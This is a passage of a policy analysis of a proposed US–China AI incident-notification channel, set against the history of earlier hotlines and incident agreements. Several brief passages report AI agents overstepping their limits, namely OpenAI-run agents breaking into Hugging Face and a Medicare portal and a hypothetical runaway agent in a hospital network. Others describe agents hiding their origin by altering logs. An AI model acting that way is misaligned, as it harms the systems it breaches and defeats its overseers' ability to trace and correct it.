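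A more ordinary crash might come from thousands of trading programs that all sell at once, each working as its owner intended. Investigators might need months to establish whether AI was the cause. Gomez and colleagues found that existing rules handle this kind of harm badly, because regulators assess each incident separately. Chan's threshold, which includes serious economic harm, would cover the crash if AI had caused it. Elmgren and Koh's might not, because a fall in prices endangers property only in a loose sense. To include crashes, the governments would have to bring in their financial regulators and decide who may see potentially market-moving messages before they become public.

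The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed on 5 December 2026 are the most difficult case. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies reported the flaws to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Their joint statement does not describe the methods or give the exact dates of the discoveries. They said that the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American encryption standards. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (AFP, in Khaleej Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend this research.

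The models helped researchers make a discovery during a test, and the companies handled it carefully. On the ordinary definition this was not an AI incident, because nothing malfunctioned and nobody lost control of a model or misused one. Yet few events this year have mattered more to the security of both countries, since Chinese banks and ministries may well rely on the same mathematics. Wei and Heim define incidents to include events that could have caused harm, and a government could stretch that wording to cover a discovery like this.

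But a government that adopted the wider definition would have to tell its rival about dangerous discoveries at its own laboratories, often before it had protected itself. The Trump administration is very unlikely to accept that, given the president's refusal to "open it up" to China, and Beijing would hardly be more willing to report its own findings. Sharing such discoveries as routine safety information would be less demanding. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, separates the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from the formal notice of a particular incident, and the cryptographic findings fit the first category much better. In Godek and Elmgren's scheme, they would belong to the routine exchange on risks, where one government could warn the other that a type of encryption was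 no longer safe without explaining how to break it.

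## What earlier hotlines and incident agreements achieved

Governments have been setting up emergency lines and incident agreements since 1963, so there is a long record to compare with the AI channel. Washington and Moscow mostly used their lines in crises, but Chinese officials have often left American calls unanswered. It is harder to tell whether small agreements lead to larger ones, because negotiators often worked on both at once.

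### Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, had to send his messages home by commercial telegram. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, he later recalled praying that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way to the telegraph office. On 20 June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line. It carried text, which gave leaders time to read carefully before they replied.

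According to an introduction printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that created the Washington–Moscow hotline, American officials used the line during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war to prevent the Soviets from misunderstanding US fleet movements in the Mediterranean, and it was used again in the 1973 war. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports dozens of uses in total. Nobody can show that a war would have started without the line, but the two governments valued it enough to modernise it three times.

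When the hotline agreement was signed, the White House (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that broader measures would follow. Within seven weeks, on 5 August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The dates do not support the idea that the smaller agreement led to the larger one. Diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and President Kennedy had announced the final round of talks ten days before the hotline agreement. The hotline opened on 30 August, after the treaty was signed. The Cuban missile crisis probably led to both agreements.

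The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents came out of the broader Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which had begun in 1969. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) explains that both governments feared a malfunction, an unauthorised act or a misread incident could start a war. Each promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental use and to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. They would use the hotline for anything that needed "prompt clarification", according to a summary from the Federation of American Scientists.

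The 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents is the Cold War agreement closest to the AI channel, because it concerns accidents with a government's own systems. Negotiators could define fairly easily when one side had to notify the other, since both knew what a nuclear weapon was and what it would mean for one to go off. The public record contains little about whether either side ever had to give such a notice. The treaties limiting missiles and missile defences followed in May 1972, but they had been the purpose of the talks from the start.

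### Fewer collisions at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly harassed each other. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes at the carrier USS Essex, killing the bomber's entire crew. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed in 1972, required commanders to keep clear of each other's formations, to use agreed signals, and not to simulate attacks or shine lights at a ship's bridge. The two navies met every year to review complaints.

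*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that after the 1972 US–Soviet agreement, the number of incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. The agreement may not explain the whole drop. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) found that incidents had already dropped markedly in late 1968 and 1969, before there was any agreement, and then risen again in 1970. Relations between the two governments were also improving when they signed, which would have calmed both navies anyway. Incidents continued after the agreement, too. Soviet warships bumped American ones in the Black Sea in 1988, and the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of a history of the subject, mentions more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 involving the Soviet or Russian and Chinese navies.

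Individual episodes are better evidence, because in some of them a complaint can be traced to a change in behaviour. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, the Soviet navy interfered with American and Japanese ships searching for wreckage. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who then commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) that the interference stopped after the Americans protested under the agreement. Also in 1983, Navy Secretary John Lehman said that some kinds of Soviet harassment had ended after the Americans raised them at an annual review. The Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

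The annual review also continued through the worst year of the period. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans alleged eight violations, most or all of them around one ship, the USS Harlan County, in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, writes that the chief of naval operations considered postponing the May meeting in Moscow. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, objected that the meeting was the place to seek redress for violations and that a delay might let the Soviets claim a breach. The American delegation went but skipped the lavish entertainment outside the capital.

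In 1973, the two governments extended the ban on simulated attacks to cover non-military ships. The agreement otherwise changed little, and it did not lead to a treaty limiting the two surface fleets.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1983, a group led by the senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that would watch around the clock for events that could lead to a nuclear incident, stay in contact during incidents of nuclear terrorism and host talks on doctrine and forces. The agreement of 15 September 1987 created only an office in the State Department and another in the Soviet defence ministry, to exchange the notifications that other agreements required. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) points out that CIA reports from the talks show the Americans proposing wider roles and the Soviet delegation insisting on nuclear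 matters only. This counts against the suspicion of some American commentators that the Reagan administration had shrunk the plan to limit Congress's influence over negotiations.

Their account is sympathetic to the centres (Rose Gottemoeller negotiated New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty that became the centres' largest source of messages), but the growth they describe is real. By 2023, the American centre was handling messages under 13 treaties and agreements with more than 50 partners besides Russia. Cyber incidents, the category closest to AI incidents, were added in 2013. The centre's own figures show only 26 cyber notifications between 2017 and 2022, compared with more than 2,000 notifications under New START in 2022 alone. Reports of missile movements are routine, whereas a message about a cyberattack is usually an accusation or an admission.

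Two episodes suggest what the centres can do in an emergency. On 11 September 2001, the United States raised its military alert level while the Pentagon's link to Moscow was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre to tell the Russians that the alert was "not directed at Russia". In 1995, Norwegian scientists notified the Russian Foreign Ministry of a research rocket launch, but for unknown reasons the notice never reached the Defence Ministry. Russian radar picked up the rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their nuclear briefcases. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the Russian centre would have passed the notice to the right people. That is plausible, though they concede there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented accidental escalation. Like OpenAI's email to Services Australia,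 the Norwegian notice arrived but did not reach anyone who knew what to do with it.

Since Russia suspended New START in February 2023, the centres have had much less to transmit. TIME reported in 2023 that officials expected Russian notifications to fall below a tenth of their 2019 level, though staff on both sides still exchanged test messages every two hours. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*), leaving no binding limits on either country's strategic weapons. The link between the centres remains in place, although the treaty had generated most of its traffic.

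### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, the model for Godek and Elmgren's AI proposal, in January 1998. The agreement lacks the detailed rules of the Soviet agreement. Redden and Saunders found that the Americans wanted its regular meetings to produce practical procedures for ships and aircraft, while the Chinese used them to raise wider political and military issues. In April 1998, the two governments announced a secure telephone link between their presidents.

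Neither helped much when a US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan on 1 April 2001. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days. The US ambassador waited twelve hours for the Foreign Ministry to take his call, according to Freeman and McFarland. Michael Green, who worked on Asia in the Bush White House, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that President George W. Bush tried twelve times to reach President Jiang Zemin, without success. The maritime consultations did not take up the collision until a special meeting in Guam that September.

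American officials then pressed for a line between the two militaries, and in 2008 they got the defence telephone link. Calls have a 48-hour notice period, but officials can talk sooner. David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, remembered that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders, but nothing happened. When Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in March 2009, the Pentagon called and the phone "just rang", said Kristen Gunness, then a Navy adviser. Both accounts come from *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), an Associated Press report published by Fortune.

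That report followed the most public failure, in February 2023. An American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin requested a call within hours. China's defence ministry declined, and its spokesman said the shootdown had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for dialogue, according to The Washington Times (2023).

The link has succeeded at least once. In the autumn of 2020, General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, used it to reassure his Chinese counterpart that Trump was not about to start a conflict before the election. Freeman and McFarland think Beijing welcomed this call because it feared an American attack and wanted to know whether one was coming, whereas in the balloon case it apparently saw no such danger. RSIS (2023), the Singapore school of international studies, gives three reasons why Chinese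 officials leave calls unanswered. Officials below the top have little authority to speak. Taking a call about American operations near China might look like accepting them. Chinese military writers treat a crisis as something to exploit, so answering early could mean losing the initiative. Chinese scholars also fear that having a way to calm crises encourages the other side to take more risks, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines*.

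Some of these reasons would apply less to AI. Unlike with a patrol off Hainan, Beijing would lose nothing by asking about a runaway American agent in a Chinese hospital network. That situation would resemble 2020, when Chinese officials wanted information. The harder case is a Chinese model that damages something in the United States. Beijing might again leave American calls unanswered until its leaders had settled on an account of what happened.

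The 2015 cyber agreement had both a rule and a hotline. That September, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to give its companies an advantage. They also created a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, and a hotline followed in 2016. The American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by Chinese groups had been falling since mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, which may therefore have confirmed a change already under way. The later dispute was about the rule. In late 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed, and American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign on behalf of state security. Beijing denied violating the agreement.

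A hotline could not settle this argument, because that required proving who was behind an intrusion and that they meant a Chinese company to profit from it. The agreement provided no way to check either.

### After Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced nothing until the evening of 28 April, after staff at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident releases radiation that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another country, the state where it happened must notify the countries at risk, directly or through the agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and further details as it learns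 them. For accidents with nuclear weapons, notification is voluntary. The United States and China are both parties to the convention.

This model has two features that a hotline between two capitals lacks. The IAEA already existed, so it could receive a notice and pass it on to everyone. Radiation is also measurable, which gives a government a reason to report a release before its neighbours detect it. Governments can still keep quiet. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied any accident there, and no government admitted to a release.

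Eight years after the convention, governments adopted a wider agreement, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, under which countries report on the safety of their power plants and question each other's reports. But Chernobyl itself was reason enough for both agreements, so it is hard to say how much the first contributed to the second.

### Do narrow channels lead to wider agreements?

| Narrow step | Nearest wider agreement | What came first |
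|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline, June 1963 | Partial ban on nuclear tests, August 1963 | The test-ban talks, by five years |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | Limits on missiles and missile defences, 1972 | The arms talks, by two years |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | None on surface fleets | – |
| Early notification convention, 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994 | The narrow step, by eight years |
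| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, September 1987 | Ban on intermediate-range missiles, December 1987 | Neither; the talks ran side by side |
| US–China maritime consultations, 1998 | Two non-binding military memoranda, 2014 | The narrow step, by 16 years |
| US–China cyber hotline, 2015–16 | Pledge against commercial hacking, 2015 | Neither; they were one deal |

Many people who want the AI talks to grow believe a modest start will help. Jake Sullivan, in an article for Arab News, defended direct dialogue between the governments "even if it is quite modest at first". ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends a working group that starts with easy exchanges of information and "ratchets up" to real cooperation. Just after the September summit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, called for a habit of talking. *Reimagining Risk Reduction* (2025),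 from VCDNP, a Vienna centre for disarmament research, makes the historical claim behind this view, which is that nuclear risk reduction and arms control developed in parallel, and that risk reduction often made arms control more likely to succeed.

Some opponents of shared rules believe this too, and it worries them. *AI Dialogue with China*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports talks and crisis channels but warns against letting them drift into enforceable limits on American companies. It points out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, and the Biological Weapons Convention both began as talks.

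Both camps probably overrate the channel. Only two of the narrow steps in the table came clearly before a wider agreement, and in the US–China case the two governments took 16 years to reach non-binding memoranda. In the others, the governments already wanted the wider agreement, or were already negotiating it, when they took the narrow step. A channel does not seem to make governments want a wider agreement, but it can make one easier to carry out once they do. The new centres carried the notifications for the 1987 missile treaty, and the defence telephone link became the route for notices under one of the 2014 memoranda.

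The opposite suspicion is that governments announce channels to look active while avoiding harder subjects. Freeman and McFarland come close to this view of the US–China record. They argue that Beijing tends to cut off contact during a crisis and negotiate a new communication mechanism afterwards, because it values the negotiation as a way to repair relations. They describe Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's November 2025 promise of new military channels as a "longstanding ritual". The September 2026 promise of another memorandum on crisis communication, 28 years after the first presidential line, fits the pattern.

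Still, none of these cases is good evidence that a narrow channel took the place of a larger agreement, because the larger agreement would have to have been within reach. The critics of the 1987 centres had the clearest complaint, but three months later the same two leaders agreed to abolish a whole class of missiles. There is no sign that Washington and Beijing were close to a broader deal when they set up their lines. The better criticism of those lines is that they often failed to provide communication during incidents.

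A narrow step can also be worth taking even if no wider agreement is likely to follow. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) sees little chance of bringing China into nuclear arms control but still recommends advance notice of missile launches, because a test that looks like an attack is dangerous with or without a treaty. An AI agent that looks like a foreign hacker is also dangerous, whether or not the two countries ever agree on wider AI rules.

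### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Washington and Moscow owned and commanded the ships and missiles that their agreements covered, but private companies build and run most frontier models. Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, saw a similar problem in a naval agreement with China. From 2005 to 2009, Chinese fisheries and ocean agencies did most of the harassing of American ships, and an agreement between the two navies would not have applied to them. An AI channel between two governments would likewise miss incidents at private companies unless each government required its companies to report them.

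The cause of an AI incident is also harder to establish. Radar shows where a missile came from, and a warship flies a flag, but an AI agent can work through rented servers in a third country and alter the logs of its activity. A government may therefore need days to find out whether it has anything to report. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers work quickly because their standard messages are in effect authorised in advance, so duty officers can send them without asking their superiors. A message about an AI incident would usually need a judgment first, and in Beijing that judgment goes to the top leadership. A text line with a button to confirm receipt, an idea Freeman and McFarland take from Christian Ruhl, would partly address this by letting a junior official acknowledge a message without answering it.

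The United States and China are also less evenly matched than the United States and the Soviet Union were by 1972. Redden and Saunders think the Soviets accepted rules at sea partly because their spy ships had begun operating off American coasts and were just as exposed to harassment. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that no such balance exists between the American and Chinese militaries, and that this makes Beijing less willing to be open. Trump claims the United States leads in AI by a year or more. If the most advanced laboratories have the strangest accidents, most of the early warnings would come from Washington, and American officials might soon ask what they were getting in return.

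Fear drove much of the earlier cooperation, and AI has not yet produced a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis or Chernobyl. But the Soviet navy's motives suggest another source of common interest. During the 1972 negotiations, a Soviet interpreter said privately that the admirals worried their own young captains, far from home, might lack the maturity for close encounters with American ships. A government that does not fully trust its own AI agents is in a similar position, and may want rules as much for its own side as for the other.

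## The case for limiting the talks to incidents

No American official or legislator seems to have publicly asked for talks limited to AI incidents. Different people make the arguments for such a limit, and for different purposes. Some senators worry about theft, trade officials want to protect American chips, and the R Street Institute warns against signing anything. Several analysts doubt that the two governments can agree on more.

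### Who has asked for what

President Trump came closest to asking for the talks to be limited. On 24 September, hours before he met Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and added "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026), he had no intention of negotiating limits on AI development. That reading is probably right, since lawmakers and AI executives had been urging him to seek a safety framework. But a president can refuse to limit development and still let officials discuss any subject. Within two days the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits in general, and in November Trump promised joint guardrails.

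Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed the incident channel, but he has wanted wider talks all along. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, quoted him on 16 September as open to discussing "shared risks". He expected the talks to cover both open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Four days later in New York, he asked for "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", and in November he added testing. Other officials were vaguer. David Perdue, the ambassador to China, said in The Daily Beast's *Trump's Big Xi Meeting Produces Single Laughable Takeaway* that the best result of Xi's visit was "to continue the conversation".

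The clearest sceptic in Congress is Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, who told Semafor in May that he doubted China was "a trustworthy partner", expected a dialogue to involve theft of intellectual property and would be "very wary of it". His doubts apply to any channel, including one limited to incidents. Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted details. Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported them and hoped they would settle parameters, "just so there is some kind of international agreement", which goes well beyond incidents. Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, thought Trump should not have given Xi a lavish welcome but still hoped for some progress on AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Trump is giving China's Xi a warm welcome*.

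The legislators who speak most about China and AI are often talking about chips. The Straits Times' *Republican China committee chair urges tough Trump line with Xi* (2026) reported that John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, sent Trump a letter on 18 September warning against concessions and calling for tighter technology restrictions. In a television interview on 15 November, he said it was important for the leaders to discuss nuclear weapons, though he did not believe they would reach any agreements (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). He may think the same about AI, but he was speaking only about nuclear weapons. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, wanted Trump to tell Xi that blocking China's access to the most advanced American AI technology was "non-negotiable". IANS's *US lawmakers urge Trump to press China on detained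 Americans, AI chips* adds that Schumer saw no conflict between this and safeguards against AI risks at home.

| Position | Who holds it | What they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts about any channel | Senator Blumenthal; some unnamed members of Trump's team | Little or nothing |
| Talks without binding limits | R Street Institute; Trump in September | Conversation and crisis lines |
| Chips must stay out of reach | Moolenaar, Schumer | No stated limit on the subjects of the AI talks |
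| Little more is possible | McGuire, Mehta, Kreps | A prediction, not a demand |
| Talks beyond incidents | Bessent, Lankford | Exchanges on testing; agreed parameters |

The unnamed officials come from the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026), which reported a week before the summit that Trump's team was still divided over whether to negotiate with China at all. The analysts in the fourth row made forecasts, and none of them argued that officials should avoid wider subjects. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, according to VOA, though he also thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington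 think tank, had expected a hotline and a promise of more talks. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

The R Street Institute would allow talks on more than incidents. It opposes enforceable limits on American companies, but it accepts voluntary norms, and its list of suitable subjects includes AI in military systems. It wants to restrict what the two governments promise more than what they discuss. Advocates of incident-only talks must also explain why discussing other subjects does harm even without an agreement. There are four main arguments that it does, and each faces a serious objection.

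### Leaked knowledge

Blumenthal's fear of theft is the simplest argument for a narrow agenda. If American officials explained how a company checks whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus, the test questions would show which steps American biologists consider hardest, and the scores would show how capable an unreleased model is. A description of the filter that blocks dangerous answers would help anyone trying to get around it. Trump made the general point to reporters after the summit, saying "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," according to CBS News.

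The objection is that an incident channel can also reveal sensitive information, sometimes more than talks about testing would. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were running inside OpenAI, and a warning about such agents reveals something to the other government about systems that the public cannot use. Officials could discuss much of pre-release testing without revealing anything new, because American companies already publish long reports on how they test their models. A Treasury official could explain who signs off on a release, or whether the testers work for the developer, without sharing any test questions.

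Officials also cannot give away the models, because the companies hold them and can refuse access. Anthropic turned down a Chinese think tank that asked to use its Mythos model, according to Semafor, which cited The New York Times. The September texts do not require companies to share anything.

A supporter of narrow talks could reply that leaks happen gradually, because delegates who meet every few months and want to show results give away a little more each time. The R Street Institute has a similar worry about the Treasury's leading role. It fears that financial negotiators will offer binding commitments and "verifiable metrics" because these look like achievements at a summit. It also complains that Beijing sent diplomats without technical training to the Biden-era talks, which limited what the two sides could discuss. Both complaints are reasonable, but they are better arguments for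 including engineers in the talks than for dropping subjects, since an engineer will usually know which details of a test are sensitive and a diplomat may not.

### The distillation dispute

The accusations of distillation make Blumenthal's distrust more persuasive now than it was in May. In April, Washington could treat distillation as the conduct of companies. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of it and said that Beijing probably knew. Washington was now partly accusing the government with which it proposed to exchange warnings.

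Beijing rejected the charge and promised to retaliate if Washington moved against Chinese AI companies, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. The dispute also lowered expectations of a dialogue meeting before the summit. On 17 September, the Los Angeles Times quoted Scott Kennedy, a specialist on the Chinese economy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who thought such a meeting "now appears entirely unlikely". He blamed a stalemate over the agenda and suspected that a summit with few guardrails would suit both leaders "just fine".

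The accusations did not stop Bessent and He Lifeng from meeting three days later. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue between the two countries, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Twelve days after making the accusations, the American government proposed a system of mutual notification. Neither side's September text mentions distillation, which Mehta had expected officials to discuss as one of the issues blocking cooperation. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told The Straits Times that more sensitive matters such as distillation could come up in later meetings, after the two sides had built some trust.

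Setting the dispute aside worked in September because Washington had accused the firms but not yet punished them. If the Commerce Department blacklisted Moonshot AI or Alibaba and Beijing carried out its threat, Chinese officials could easily cancel an AI meeting as part of the response, however narrow its agenda.

A narrow agenda also does nothing to prevent distillation. A firm needs only one or more accounts to collect a model's answers, so Chinese firms could do this before the dialogue existed and could continue if Washington closed it. American companies can block suspicious accounts, and the government can impose sanctions. It is consistent to prefer those tools to negotiation. But if Washington ever wants Beijing to restrain its companies, officials will have to raise distillation in the wider dialogue or the trade talks, because the incident channel is a poor place for an argument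 over intellectual property.

### What Washington could learn

Information would flow both ways, and some former American officials think Washington would gain from that. At an Asia Society event in San Francisco in July, Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, described talks with China on AI as "self-preservation from a national security standpoint". She said that talking is how Americans learn where China is going with AI and what its successes and failures are. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports her remarks and the view of several former officials that dialogue is useful even for its own sake.

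Chu went further and asked whether Washington wanted to cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument is awkward to make in public, because if Chinese officials believe that the Americans come to the meetings to look for weaknesses, they will say less and may suspect that a request for information about an incident is espionage. Looking for weaknesses conflicts with exchanging information most directly in the incident channel, where each side needs the other to be frank about its own failures.

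Still, American officials could learn a good deal without either side giving up secrets. China already has a process for approving the release of advanced models, while Washington adopted only a loose federal framework in the summer. Officials could ask who in Beijing decides, what tests they require and whether they have ever held a model back. The answers matter to Americans because Chinese models are already in use outside China. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that when agents built on OpenAI models attacked the company, the safeguards on closed American models prevented his team from using them for defence. His team used an open Chinese model instead, Roytburg reported. An American company therefore relied in an emergency on a Chinese model, and the US government knows little about how it was tested.

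Bessent seems to hold a milder version of Chu's view. In New York he called "more transparency between the number one and the number two AI powers" very important, which is almost the opposite of Trump's remark that the leader does not open up. The president and his chief negotiator probably disagree about what transparency covers. Trump was talking about American technology, while Bessent wanted to know about common threats. An agenda that listed what delegates may not discuss, such as the inner workings of unreleased models, would satisfy both.

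### Chips as the price of cooperation

The best evidence that Beijing would use wider talks to bargain over chips is the 2024 Geneva meeting, where Chinese delegates quickly turned to export controls. Looser chip controls were still among Xi's top requests in September, according to Roytburg. Supporters of narrow talks argue that the more Washington wants from the dialogue, the more Beijing can demand in return, and that a president who likes deals might eventually make concessions on chips.

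The American side dealt with this in September by separating the subjects. After the New York meeting, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls had not been on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI, The Business Times reported. Asked after the summit about a possible sale of a small quantity of high-quality chips that need export licences, he called such chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and said they were not part of the negotiations, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails 'Very Productive' Talks With Xi Jinping, Says 'Tremendous Things' Ahead*.

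This separation is weaker than it sounds. Bessent and Greer handle AI, tariffs and rare earths (metals that Western industry largely buys from China) with the same Chinese counterparts, so a Chinese negotiator who wants to connect chips and AI does not have to wait for another meeting or approach another ministry. Only an agreement about the agenda keeps chips out of the AI talks, and Curi and Caputo reported before the New York meeting that the agenda would stay flexible.

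A test came in November, when the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Treasury and the State Department had helped draft the rules, so Bessent's department was helping to restrict chips while he led the AI dialogue. In Shenzhen, Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety. Bessent then confirmed that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

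Beijing protested about chips and continued to talk about AI safety, and there is no public sign that it made one depend on the other. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Washington had asked for very little and Beijing had little to bargain over. If American officials asked to see how Chinese laboratories test their models, Beijing might ask for concessions in return.

Beijing also has better ways to put pressure on Washington than the AI talks. Last year it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which affected manufacturers in several countries. Trump has shown only moderate enthusiasm for AI diplomacy, so a threat to withdraw from it would not worry him much. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, thought China's priority in Shenzhen was to stop the "spiral of additional export controls", and that its best way to do so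 was to keep Trump friendly. If she is right, the two countries bargain over chips across their whole relationship, and removing subjects from the AI agenda would not end that bargaining.

Congress has a more direct remedy. Moolenaar wants to write the chip controls into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, so that they outlast the present administration. Schumer supports similar legislation and accused Trump of obstructing it. Bessent says the administration already has the powers it needs. If the law made the controls hard to waive, the president could not trade them away, and American officials could discuss AI safety as widely as they liked. Moolenaar has said that some chips pose no threat to national security, and a law that exempted them would leave room for ordinary commerce in older chips, which trade negotiators could use.

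### What the leader stands to lose

The strongest argument against shared limits is that they would let China catch up with the United States even if neither side cheated. Suppose both countries promise not to train any model above a certain level of ability, which American laboratories reach today and Chinese ones will reach in a year. For that year the promise restricts only the United States, while Chinese engineers can work as fast as before. By the end of the year, the American lead is gone.

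Trump put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and said that some people thought two. If Chinese progress continued unchanged, a six-month American pause would cut a one-year lead in half and a two-year lead by a quarter. Among those who make this argument, Bessent has warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race, and Sarah Heck, who runs public policy at Anthropic, said in September, "You cannot do safety from second place".

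The calculation assumes that Chinese firms would keep up their pace without new American models to learn from. Officials who accuse those firms of large-scale distillation have reason to doubt this. If copying explains much of China's progress, an American pause would slow China too, at least once its firms had learned what they could from the models already on sale.

R Street also warns that a country may defect from an agreement, and gives two examples. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty of 1922, after the other powers had planned their fleets around its limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built a huge weapons programme. Both examples are weaker than they look. The naval treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to the United States or Britain, so while it lasted it protected the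 stronger powers' lead. President Nixon had given up the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before the convention existed, so the treaty did not take away an arsenal that Washington wanted to keep, although it may have made American officials less suspicious of Moscow.

R Street argues more convincingly that AI has no equivalent of tonnage. The number of parameters in a model, which are the values that training adjusts, is a poor guide to what the model can do, and a research programme that breaks a limit looks much like one that respects it. Separately, top American officials doubt that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement, which is a problem for any shared rule.

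The argument about lost advantage concerns limits on building more capable models. A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons decisions does not slow any laboratory, and neither does comparing testing methods. R Street itself accepts that voluntary norms and coordination need not hold American companies back. The argument is therefore a good reason to refuse shared limits on capability, but not a reason to restrict the talks to incidents.

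The United States may also be best placed to negotiate while it is ahead. Bessent said in May that it could hold these talks because it was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). If the Chinese catch up, Washington will have less to offer and less influence over the terms. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought China was becoming more willing to discuss an agreement as it appeared to fall behind, and pointed to Xi's mention of loss of control over AI in a July speech. Daniel Remler, now at the Center for a New American Security, accepted that the Communist Party would dislike an uncontrollable AI, but thought it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing wanted to negotiate about it "from a perceived position of disadvantage".

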